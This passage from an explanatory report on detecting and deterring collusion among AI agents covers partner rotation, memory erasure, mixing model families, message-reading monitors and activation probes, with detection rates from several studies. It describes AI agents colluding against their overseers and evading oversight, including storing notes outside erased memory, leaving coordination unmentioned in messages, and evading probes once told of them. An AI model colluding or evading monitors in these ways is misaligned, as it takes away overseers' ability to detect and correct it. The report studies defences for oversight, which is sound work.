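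The effect of changing an agent's partner depends on how many decisions the agents make between changes. Agents that respond in ten seconds have 360 rounds in an hour to punish a report, so changing partners hourly hardly affects them. Drawing a new reviewer at random for each piece of code would be more effective. The experiment in which learning agents charged more when they kept the same partner supports the idea that changing partners makes coordination harder, though those agents were not language models.

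Rotation fails if the agents' reputations follow them. A shared log that names past reporters lets a new partner continue the punishment. In a small group, a betrayed agent could also start reporting on everyone it meets, and the retaliation would spread until it reached the original reporter. The main drawback of rotation is that a new partner has to learn the project from the beginning.

Erasing agents' memories should have a similar effect, because an agent cannot punish a report it does not remember. But erasing memories also disrupts long tasks and makes it harder to hold an agent to account later. Agents can get around it by storing notes elsewhere. In the 2026 incident, the founder of the message board handed its notes to a successor, so erasing each agent's own memory would not have broken up the group.

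Neither measure does much against agents that share a goal or expect their copies to act alike, since these agents can coordinate without the threat of punishment. Mixing model families is meant to counter such agents. Idowu and colleagues recommend it on the grounds that copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same plan without communicating.

The evidence on whether mixing different models reduces collusion is inconsistent. In the market studied by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, collusion was scored from 0 to 4. Without rules, pairs of different models averaged 3.2 and pairs of identical models averaged 3.0, a small difference that gives no sign that mixing helped. Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiments also gave inconsistent results. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games, many alliances failed because the model chosen as a partner refused.

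These results suggest that an overseer should choose models based on how they respond to offers to collude, not just on how much they differ from each other. A model that refuses to collude must also be good enough at the job, or the team loses more than it gains.

### Looking for collusion inside the model

Reading agents' messages is an unreliable way to detect collusion. In slides for a *Cooperative AI seminar*, Nakamura and colleagues report that a language model judging the messages in their team experiments either missed collusion that showed up in the agents' results or flagged collusion that the results did not show.

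An overseer can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing text). In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, first released in April 2026, Rose and colleagues combine the probe scores of all the agents in a group. They trained the probes on simulated committee discussions and applied them unchanged to a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a teammate when to raise its bets.

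Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) measured detectors' performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random colluding case above a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best method for each of four open-weight models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

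No method for combining the scores was best across models and tasks, so an overseer would not know in advance which to use. The colluders in these tests had instructions to collude, and the probes transferred only partly to settings where collusion had emerged without instructions. Reading the messages would not have helped much in one of those settings, where the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

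Mohsin and Rahman showed in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026) that collusion probes mostly detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. They ran 2,500 committee discussions among copies of Qwen3-14B, in which some agents were told to collude but refused. A probe built with the published method could not distinguish these refusers from colluders, scoring 0.46. A second probe, trained with refusers among its honest examples, scored 1.00, but only 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

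Second, they found that a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.99 after the committee had voted but was useless beforehand. Third, text-based detectors often have nothing to find, because in 57 percent of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the group's hidden aim before the vote.

Mohsin and Rahman also gave agents the instruction and let them choose whether to follow it. They then trained a probe to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused. Both groups had the same instruction, so this probe had to rely on the decision. The table shows the share of collusion attempts each detector caught before the vote while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest discussions.

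| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Best reader of what agents argued publicly | 5% |
| Published probe method | 6% |
| Best language model judge | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' decisions | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |

The 86 percent comes largely from the probe recognizing the instruction. An overseer that can read all of an agent's instructions would not need a probe for that, but a probe can help if the overseer cannot see the instruction, for example because an attacker has slipped it into the agent's input.

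Probes may also detect a goal that comes from training. When Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents and gave them no instruction, the 86 percent probe separated them from honestly trained agents with a score of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold set on the earlier data, it flagged 21 percent of discussions with honestly trained agents. The decision probe raised no false alarms at its threshold but caught only 14 percent of the discussions with colluders.

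Even a 1 percent false alarm rate is a problem when collusion is rare. If 100 of every 100,000 groups colluded, the decision probe would catch about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest groups. Only about 4 percent of its alarms would be real, so an overseer could not treat an alarm as proof.

An imperfect detector could still deter collusion. If it caught 45 percent of violations in each round of the silence-or-report game, a penalty of 4.5 would cancel the gain of 2. An honest agent would lose only 0.045 a round on average to false alarms. This calculation assumes the detector keeps working once agents have a reason to evade it. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, telling agents about the detector lowered one version's success rate from 87 to 71 percent, and also telling the colluders to evade it lowered the rate to 55 percent. Agents trained against a detector might evade it more often.

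The overseer also needs access to every agent's activations, which it usually lacks when it rents a closed model from another company. Detectors can also mistake useful cooperation for collusion. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt a second published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88 percent of colluders, but also 76 percent of agents that used a private channel to coordinate honestly. The decision probe's worst false alarms also came from honest coordinators. An overseer that automatically punished every flagged agent could teach its agents to stop coordinating even when the task requires it.
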